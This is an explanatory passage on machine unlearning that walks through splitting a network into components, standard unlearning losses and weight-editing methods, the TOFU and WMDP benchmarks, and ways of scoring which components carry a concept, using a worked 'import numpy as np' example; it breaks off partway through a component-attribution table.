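# Finding and removing a concept inside a neural network by splitting the network into components

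## What it means to remove a concept, and what a component is

Machine unlearning research tries to remove something specific from a trained model, such as one person's phone number or knowledge about pathogens. Researchers first pursued it because of Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. They wondered whether a company could comply without retraining its whole model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim widened with generative models. Researchers now also try to control what a model produces, for reasons of copyright and safety as well as privacy.

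A trained neural network is a large collection of numbers. If an analyst could split those numbers into parts that each do one small job, and find the parts responsible for an unwanted concept, deleting those parts might remove the concept and leave the rest of the network working. "Concept" here loosely means any knowledge, association or ability that someone wants to remove. A component is any part someone gets by splitting a network to study or edit it, and a decomposition is a way of writing the network as a combination of components.

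Python programmers nearly always load the numerical library numpy with the line "import numpy as np", so a language model trained on public code completes "import numpy as" with "np". Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, used this completion as an extreme case of a narrow target. Suppose someone wants to remove this concept from a model. The model should stop making this completion, but still complete "import pandas as" (another library) with "pd" and handle all other text as before.

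### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, stored in tables called weight matrices, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Editing the weights therefore changes the model permanently, whereas activations have to be changed again on every run.

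*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers around one shared channel. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer adds its result to that list, and the running total is the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying what the layer has computed by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into scores for the next token.

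The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. A head's query and key matrices determine how strongly a position draws on each earlier position, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. In the numpy example, the model makes its prediction at the token "as", which by itself gives no hint of numpy, so at least one head has to bring information forward from the previous token.

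An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. One matrix expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. The entries in the longer list are the neurons. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with four blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each attention layer has six heads, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Excluding the embedding and unembedding, the model has 24 weight matrices containing about 28 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

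If we rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So the 768 individual coordinates have no special meaning. If anything in the stream has a meaning, it is a direction, which is a fixed mixture of coordinates.

### One direction read, one direction written

The simplest matrix that acts on directions is a rank-one matrix, which has the form $UV^\top$, where $V$ is a list of numbers as long as the input and $U$ is a list as long as the output. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $V^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ points along $V$, and returns $U$ multiplied by that number. Any part of the input at right angles to $V$ has no effect on the output.

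Here is a two-by-two weight matrix as the sum of two rank-one pieces:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece reads the direction $(1,1)$ and writes $(1,2)$. The second reads $(1,-1)$ and writes $(1,-1)$. For the input $x=(1,1)$, the first piece reads a value of 2 and the second reads 0, so the output is $2\cdot(1,2)=(2,4)$. For $x=(1,-1)$, the first reads 0 and the second reads 2, so the output is $2\cdot(1,-1)=(2,-2)$.

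Deleting the second piece leaves the output for $(1,1)$ at $(2,4)$ and changes the output for $(1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. If $(1,-1)$ stood for "numpy" and $(1,1)$ for "pandas", this would remove "numpy" without affecting "pandas". But the input $(1,0)$ overlaps with both reading directions, so its output changes from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$. The deletion unintentionally damages whatever $(1,0)$ stood for. Researchers call this problem entanglement, meaning that the thing to forget and the things to keep share representations or weights.

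A harder problem is that the same $W$ can be split into different rank-one pieces, such as $(2,1)^\top(1,0)+(0,3)^\top(0,1)$. Both splits add up to $W$, so a method that decomposes weights needs a further criterion to decide which pieces the network really uses as units. Much of the difficulty of the whole approach comes from finding that criterion.

Bushnaq and colleagues call a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix a subcomponent. One MLP matrix in their model contains about 2.4 million numbers, while each of its subcomponents can be specified with 3,840.

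### Why one neuron need not mean one concept

Neurons are a natural but flawed choice of component. The network is already divided into them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a very small network. The network compresses five features $x$ into two numbers, $h=Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct them as $x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are often active, the trained network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is rarely active, it represents all five as overlapping directions in the plane.

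The overlap is tolerable when features are rare. Five directions spread evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature registers as about 0.31 on each of its two nearest neighbors and as a negative number on the other two. A slightly negative $b$ together with the ReLU sets all four of these values to zero. Interference occurs only when two features are active at once, which seldom happens with rare features.

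This arrangement makes it hard to delete a single feature. Neither axis of the plane corresponds to just one feature, so switching off an axis harms several. Erasing a single feature's direction also harms the others, because it flattens the plane to a line, where the other four can't be kept apart. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the damage would be of the same kind but much milder.

Researchers disagree about whether superposition describes the neurons of real language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part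 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition only in the residual stream. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

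This dispute matters less for removing a concept than it might seem. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's role is easy to understand, but deleting it to remove the hacking tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of who wrote that Gospel. They also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

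### Switching a part off and measuring the change

Ablation means switching a component off, either to see what changes or to remove its effect permanently. To ablate subcomponents, we multiply each one, $UV^\top$, by a number $m$ between 0 and 1 before adding them up again. Setting $m=1$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged, $m=0$ ablates it fully, and values in between ablate it partially.

To measure the change, researchers compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution over tokens and $Q$ the edited one, then

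$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the original model gives "np" a probability of 0.9, and we treat all other tokens as a single outcome with probability 0.1. If an edit lowers the probability of "np" to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002, and if it lowers it to 0.01, the divergence is about 3.8.

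A good removal therefore shows high divergence on the text the model should forget and very low divergence everywhere else. Low divergence on ordinary text is direct evidence that the model still behaves as it did before on that text. High divergence on "import numpy as" is less informative because it shows only that the output has changed, and a model that now prints gibberish there would score just as well.

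### Three things that people call removal

Removing a concept can mean any of three things. The first is undoing the influence of certain training data, so that the weights are what they would have been if the model had never processed it. The second is removing the knowledge itself, whichever texts it came from. The third is stopping an output, so that the model, or the software around it, no longer prints "np" after "import numpy as".

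Removing a concept's examples from the training data may not remove the concept from the model. A model trained without any "import numpy as np" lines may still learn the abbreviation from programs that call "np.array" near a mention of numpy. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues argue that a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because generative models generalize beyond their examples. In their view, a developer can delete discrete items from a dataset before training, but a general concept is a pattern spread across many items, and a trained model, unlike a database, has no records to look up and delete.

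A filter that blocks the word "np" has the opposite defect, because it stops the output but leaves every weight untouched. This is the simplest case of suppression, which keeps a concept from showing in the output, whereas erasure removes the stored information. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes other ways to suppress a concept, by acting on the input, the hidden activations or the output scores, and attributes their appeal to the difficulty of guaranteeing full erasure. A change to the weights can also only suppress a concept, if it blocks access to the information without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge in this way.

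Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that only its maker can run, but it is a poor defense once other people have the weights and can train the model further.

### What to compare the edited model with

Any test of removal needs examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) define the forget set as pairs of prompts and undesirable outputs, and the retain set as pairs of harmless prompts and outputs that the model should still produce. Here the forget set would pair "import numpy as" with "np", and the retain set would include the pandas line along with plenty of ordinary code and English. They set four requirements for an unlearning method. Outputs on the forget set should move well away from the unwanted answer, as should outputs on rewordings that the method never processed. Outputs on the retain set should stay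 close to what they were. The procedure should also take less compute than training a new model on cleaned data.

A model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples is also the ideal comparison, because those examples cannot have affected its weights. Researchers call this retraining the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because retraining guarantees only that specific data is absent, not that related knowledge or outputs are. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so in most work the retrained model is only a hypothetical reference point.

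A model that had never seen numpy's abbreviation would still have to predict something after "import numpy as". It might repeat "numpy" or shorten the name by analogy with other libraries, and it would probably sometimes predict "np". Removing the abbreviation should therefore lower the probability of "np" to whatever a model that had never seen it would give, and forcing the probability to zero goes too far.

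The retrained model is also a standard for checking whether the edited model has hidden knowledge. A relearning test briefly trains the edited model on a little of the removed material, or on something related, and checks whether the concept returns faster or more fully than it would in a model that never had it.

### The task in steps

Put together, removing a concept by way of components takes six steps.

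1. State the target. Write down the forget and retain sets, and settle whether the target is only the import line or also later uses of "np" in the same program.
2. Decompose the network into components, whether neurons, directions in the activations or rank-one pieces of the weights.
3. Pick the components to delete. A part that matters for "import numpy as" and for nothing else is a good candidate. A part that is active at the start of every line of text is not, even if the numpy completion depends on it.
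4. Edit the model, most simply by ablating the chosen components permanently.
5. Check for side effects on general text. Averages can hide severe damage to a few inputs, so Vigouroux and Sharkey also look at the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens.
6. Test for return, with reworded prompts and with a relearning test.

Success in the numpy case would mean that the edited model gives "np" about the same probability as a model retrained without that completion, both in a bare prompt and in the middle of a real program. "Import pandas as" would still lead to "pd", and the divergence on other text would stay near zero. With a little further training on numpy code, the edited model would learn "np" no faster than a model that had never seen it. Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the completion with almost no effect on other text, but they call it a relatively easy target,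 a short memorized sequence tied to particular tokens. They expect removing world knowledge from a language model to take more work, both in choosing the texts that define the target and in designing the edit.

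## Deciding what to remove, and what unlearning methods change

Someone has to write examples of a concept before a training algorithm can remove it, because the algorithm can't take the concept itself as input. The algorithm then changes the model's behavior on those examples and, ideally, on similar ones. For numpy's abbreviation, one line of code might be enough. For a person or a branch of virology, it is much less obvious which examples to include, and that choice also determines which tests the edited model has to pass.

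### Stating the target

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of unlearning target. Instance-level unlearning removes the answer to one question about a person, entity-level removes everything about the person, and behavior-level removes a bad habit. Their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), covers the entity level. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can have learned about them only from this dataset. Fine-tuning a second copy on only the remaining authors also takes little compute, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, a model that is usually hypothetical.

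To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues use a truth ratio. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a reworded correct answer and $\mathcal A$ a set of five wrong answers in the same form. Then

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is an average probability per token. One question asks in which genre the invented Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the right answer 0.8 per token and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model that had never met Montenegro would have little reason to prefer either, and its ratio would be closer to 1.

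Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares these ratios between the edited model and the model that never saw the forgotten authors, across all the forget questions. A value above 0.05 conventionally counts as meaningful forgetting. An edited model that now strongly favors wrong answers also fails, because its ratios are too high. Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, and the smallest task has just 40 questions, so the test could miss a real one. TOFU measures kept knowledge with "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one score near zero pulls the result down sharply.

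A topic is a looser target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover precursors and neighbors of dangerous knowledge as a proxy for it, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Unlearning succeeds if the model's accuracy falls close to 25%, the rate for guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Unlearning methods are not allowed to train on the questions. For biosecurity, the forget set is a collection of research papers, so the effect has to carry over to the exam questions.

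WMDP has no retrained model to compare with. A model never trained on those papers might still score above 25% by reasoning from ordinary biology, so the ideal score is unknown. If the real target is an ability, such as making a weapon, the questions measure it even less directly. Li and colleagues point out that a model can score well but still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

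The target of removal can also be a list of facts, which is broader than one fact and narrower than a whole topic. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, took claims from scientific papers and wrote up to eight questions about each, in formats such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. They divided the questions into two sets, unlearned one set and tested on both. They used gradient difference, a standard method that trains the model away from the answers to be forgotten and toward the ones to be kept. OLMo-3-7B's rate of exact answers fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other questions about the same claims. Unlearning therefore partly succeeded if the target was a set of prompts, but achieved almost nothing if the target was the claims themselves.

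### When forget and retain data overlap

Unlearning tends to damage knowledge similar to what it removes. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, the model's answers about the other invented authors got worse almost as fast as its answers about the removed ones. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its answers about world facts hardly changed.

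Boglioni and colleagues met the same problem with invented personal details. In early tests, some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets held the same kind of detail. Their main experiments therefore always use different kinds for the two sets, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep. This is easier than most real requests, which require removing one person's phone number while keeping everyone else's.

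One remedy is to fill the retain set with data closely related to the target, which Maini and colleagues expect to work well. Li and colleagues, however, found that their own method, RMU, worked better with general Wikipedia text than with the harmless biology and computing text they had collected, because the closer material retaught the model some of the removed knowledge. With the Wikipedia text, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, but not of college-level biology and computer science.

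A retain set also protects little beyond what it contains. In one experiment by Paul and colleagues, on medical claims with a Llama model, forgetting did carry over to the second set of questions, where exact answers fell from 56% to 15%. Scores on the retain questions rose, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 65% to 47%, so the method had damaged knowledge outside the retain set.

The model's internal structure plausibly causes some of this damage, and Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the topic to forget. They varied the share of training during which biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights, which varied how separate the models' representations of biology were from the rest. At an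 equal level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on retained text as the most entangled one under two unlearning methods, and somewhat less under a third method. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, were damaged more than the retained topics. Neither the data nor the unlearning method can explain the difference between the models, though the special training may have changed other properties of the models too.

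### Lowering the probability of an answer

Most unlearning methods continue training with a new loss. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general form as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

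**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. It drops the retain term and uses

$$\ell_f=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Minimizing this loss makes the unwanted answer less likely, but the loss has no lower bound. It is about −0.1 when "np" has probability 0.9, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score of "np" is $1-p$, so it grows as "np" becomes less likely, from 0.1 at the start to nearly 1 when the probability is close to zero.

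Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Forget quality improves for a few steps and then falls, utility drops to zero, and the model writes gibberish. When they removed 1% of the TOFU authors, the best time to stop was the sixth training step, and they found no pattern for predicting the best step on other tasks.

**Gradient difference** keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain loss:

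$$L=\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

It makes the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely. The retain data slow the damage, but the first term can still decrease without limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that this version collapses too.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

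$$\ell_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the ascent loss multiplied by the weight

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$ and an original probability of 0.9, the weight on an example starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the model's probability reaches 0.09, and to 0.02 at 0.009, so training on that example nearly stops. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent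 removes the targeted data more strongly.

**SimNPO** drops the frozen copy. Fan and colleagues noticed that NPO judges every example by how far it has moved from its own starting point. Take two single-token answers with original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. NPO gives both a weight of 1 at the start, although the second was hardly known in the first place. SimNPO uses

$$\ell_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

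where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the two answers now start with weights of 0.95 and 0.18, so most of the effort goes into the one that the model knows well. Boglioni and colleagues treat SimNPO as the state of the art among gradient-based methods.

None of these forget losses specifies what the model should output instead. NPO with a retain loss usually produces a fluent sentence with wrong details, which is close to what a model that never learned the facts would produce, but this comes from the retain data and the gradual pace of unlearning. The losses also treat every token of an answer the same. *SoK* gives the example of a sentence stating when the author of an invented book was born. Training against the whole sentence also weakens "was born in", which isn't part of the information to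 be removed.

### Scrambling the internal representation

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, acts on activations in the middle of the network. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the same activations in the original model. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb E_{x\in D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

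Here $u$ is a random direction, fixed at the start, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The first term pushes the activations of every token in hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers can't process properly. The second term holds the activations on retained text where they were.

RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. All other weights keep their original values, including any that hold hazardous facts. Li and colleagues concede that the method may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. The loss has no term for the model's output, so the output depends on how the later layers process the scrambled vector.

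### Rewriting a matrix at a chosen site

Another family of methods starts from a theory of where facts are. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, give the usual formula for an MLP layer as a memory:

$$M=\sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its value vector, the fixed vector in the layer's second matrix that the neuron adds to the stream. On this view, the first half of the layer detects a pattern and the second half adds the information associated with it.

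Editing methods treat a layer's full list of neuron activities as a key $k$ and the layer's output $v=Wk$ as the value stored under it, where $W$ is the second matrix. At the token "numpy", the key would be the pattern of active neurons, and the value might include information that later helps produce "np". To change a fact, these methods compute a new value $v_*$ for the fact's key $k_*$ and alter $W$ so that $Wk_*=v_*$.

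**ROME**, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes this change exactly while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, and it reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The edit is a rank-one matrix.

ROME subtracts exactly the second rank-one piece of the two-by-two matrix from the previous section if the key for numpy is $(1,-1)$, its new value is zero, and ordinary text uses all directions equally. In this case, editing the fact is the same operation as ablating the subcomponent, and does the same damage to the output for $(1,0)$.

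**MEMIT** extends the idea to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the keys as the columns of $K_*$ and the new values as the columns of $V_*$, its update for one layer is

$$W'=W+(V_*-WK_*)\,K_*^\top\big(\lambda C+K_*K_*^\top\big)^{-1}$$

This is a compromise and not an exact fit. A larger $\lambda$ protects ordinary text better and rewrites the chosen facts less completely.

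**AlphaEdit**, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, protects a collection of other keys, $K_0$, by projection:

$$W'=W+\Delta P,\qquad PK_0=0$$

Because $P$ maps every protected key to zero, $W'K_0=WK_0$ for any $\Delta$, so the method can fit $\Delta$ to the facts it should change. In practice, $P$ keeps directions along which the protected keys have only small components, so the protection is approximate.

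In the small example, protecting $(1,0)$ gives a new matrix with rows $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$, which sends numpy's key to zero and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ at $(2,1)$. But the output for $(1,1)$, the key for pandas, changes from $(2,4)$ to $(4,2)$ because it wasn't protected. If we protect pandas as well, no direction is left and numpy can't be edited. A real MLP layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room for edits, but similar facts probably still have similar keys. This fits what Boglioni and colleagues found when they applied AlphaEdit to personal details: stronger settings lowered the forget and retain scores almost equally.

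These formulas determine the new matrix once someone has chosen the layer, the key and the new value. They change nothing else in the network. The network may still give the old answer if another layer also holds the fact or if a reworded prompt produces a different key.

### Why a loss on outputs leaves the weights open

Suppose two neurons raise the score of "np" after "import numpy as", one by 3 and the other by 2, and unlearning has to lower the total from 5 to 2. Training could stop the first neuron from firing by changing what it reads. It could erase the neuron's value vector without changing when the neuron fires. Or it could leave both neurons unchanged and make a third contribute −3. The score is 2 in all three cases, so a loss on the output can't distinguish them, but only erasing the value vector removes what the first neuron stored.

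A retain loss rules out solutions that harm performance on the retain set, but a few thousand examples can't determine billions of weights. Training can reach different remaining solutions depending on its starting point, its step size and which weights it may change. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning mostly altered how the model retrieves values and left the value vectors in place.

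They also tried a stricter loss that trained each MLP layer's output to match that of a model that had never seen the forget set. They had confined the forget data to a known 10% of the value vectors, but editing a different 10% matched the target outputs about as well as editing the correct ones. So even supervising every layer's output didn't identify the weights that had learned the data. This fits with Boglioni and colleagues' finding that SimNPO's changes were almost unrelated to where the data were stored.

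### Where the scores stand

Results on TOFU depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality while largely preserving utility when removing 10% of the authors, and that with tuned weights it could handle even 90%. They evaluated each method at the point where it forgot best. Lee and colleagues instead compared methods at the point where utility had fallen to 95% of its original value, using newer models and letting NPO edit only a tenth of the value vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the logarithm of forget quality was −20.4 before unlearning and −14.9 at best afterwards. The 0.05 threshold is −1.3 in base-10 logarithms or −3.0 in natural ones, so the edited model was still easy to tell apart from one that had never seen the authors.

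An unlearning method can score very high without removing anything from the weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the 1% task. Its method trains a helper model to memorize the forget set, then subtracts the helper's output scores from those of the original model, whose weights don't change.

On WMDP, RMU came close to guessing as early as 2024. Li and colleagues measured these accuracies, in percent, before and after:

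| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), scores lower than RMU on both the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions for Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. On Zephyr-7B, RMU already scored only about six points above guessing in biosecurity and three in cybersecurity, so UUE had little room to lower the scores further. There is also little room to improve the average MMLU score, which doesn't show RMU's largest known side effect, the loss of virology and computer security knowledge.

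## Locating a concept in neurons, attention heads and layers

A loss on outputs doesn't specify which weights will change, so an alternative is to find the parts responsible for the concept first and edit only those. The easiest parts to try are those already in the architecture. For example, the small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained has 24 attention heads and 12,288 neurons. Splitting a network this way needs no extra training, and each part is easy to switch off. The difficulty is scoring how relevant each part is to the concept.

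Three common kinds of score can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose three components affect what a model predicts after "import numpy as":

- H is an attention head that carries the name of the library forward to the token "as".
- N is a neuron that fires when that name is numpy, and raises the score of "np".
- G is a neuron that fires after "as" in any import line, and raises the scores of all common abbreviations, including "np" and "pd".

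Let $h$, $n$ and $g$ be 1 while a component works and 0 once someone ablates it. Suppose the scores are

$$f_{\text{np}}=1+2g+4hn,\qquad f_{\text{pd}}=1+2g+4h$$

N detects the name that H supplies, so it adds its 4 points only if H works. A different neuron plays the same role after "import pandas as", and we leave it intact. In the intact model, "np" and "pd" both score 7. Ablating N lowers "np" to 3 and leaves "pd" at 7, which is what we want. Ablating H lowers both to 3.

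### Activation contrast

The cheapest score compares how active a component is on prompts with the concept and on similar prompts without it. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, a method for image generators, use prompt pairs such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", and compute

$$S=\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the component's mean responses to the concept prompts and the background prompts, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of its background responses. Subtracting $\sigma_b$ filters out components whose background activity is so variable that the difference may be noise.

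In the numpy example, N might average 3.0 on numpy lines and 0.2 on other import lines, with a standard deviation of 0.3, for a score of 2.5. G might average 5.0 on numpy lines and 4.9 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its score is 0. H writes something for every library, so its score would also be about 0, and the method correctly picks out N.

This depends on the background prompts. If they were ordinary English sentences, G would hardly fire on them and would look specific to numpy, but deleting it would harm the network's performance on pandas.

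A deeper problem is that the score measures what a component responds to, which may differ from what it does. A neuron that fires on "numpy" and promotes the word "array" could score as high as N, but deleting it wouldn't affect the import line. The score could also miss a neuron that promotes a concept without responding to it. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automated description of when their "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, although the neuron promotes that name in the output.

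### Causal tracing

Causal tracing intervenes in the computation instead of only observing it. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the same paper as the editing method ROME. It needs three kinds of run:

1. Run the model on a factual prompt, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and store all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the right answer becomes much less likely.
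3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one stored activation back in its place.

The indirect effect of component $i$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ that this restores:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i=P_{\text{noisy, }i\text{ restored}}(y)-P_{\text{noisy}}(y)$$

In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, so Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts. They designed ROME to edit one of those layers.

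In the small example, adding noise to "numpy" leaves H with no useful information to carry, and the score of "np" falls from 7 to 3. Restoring H's output makes N fire and brings the score back to 7. Restoring N's activity directly also brings the score back to 7. Restoring G doesn't change the score, because G never depended on the name. The indirect effects are therefore 4 points for H, 4 for N and 0 for G.

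Tracing correctly rules out G, but it can't distinguish N from H, which pandas also needs. It shows that a component's activity is enough to restore the answer, but not what else the component does or whether the model needs it.

### Component attribution

Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate the effects of deletion directly. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates many random subsets of components and records the model's output on a given input each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

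$$\hat f(s)=b+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if component $i$ was kept and 0 if it was ablated. The weight $w_i$ is the component's estimated effect on that output. With only three components, we can run all eight combinations:

| Components kept | Score of "np" | Score of "pd" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| G | 3 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 5 |
| N | 1 | 1 |
| G, H | 3 | 7 |
| G, N | 3 | 3 |
| H, N | 5 | 5 |
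| G, H, N | 7 | 7 |

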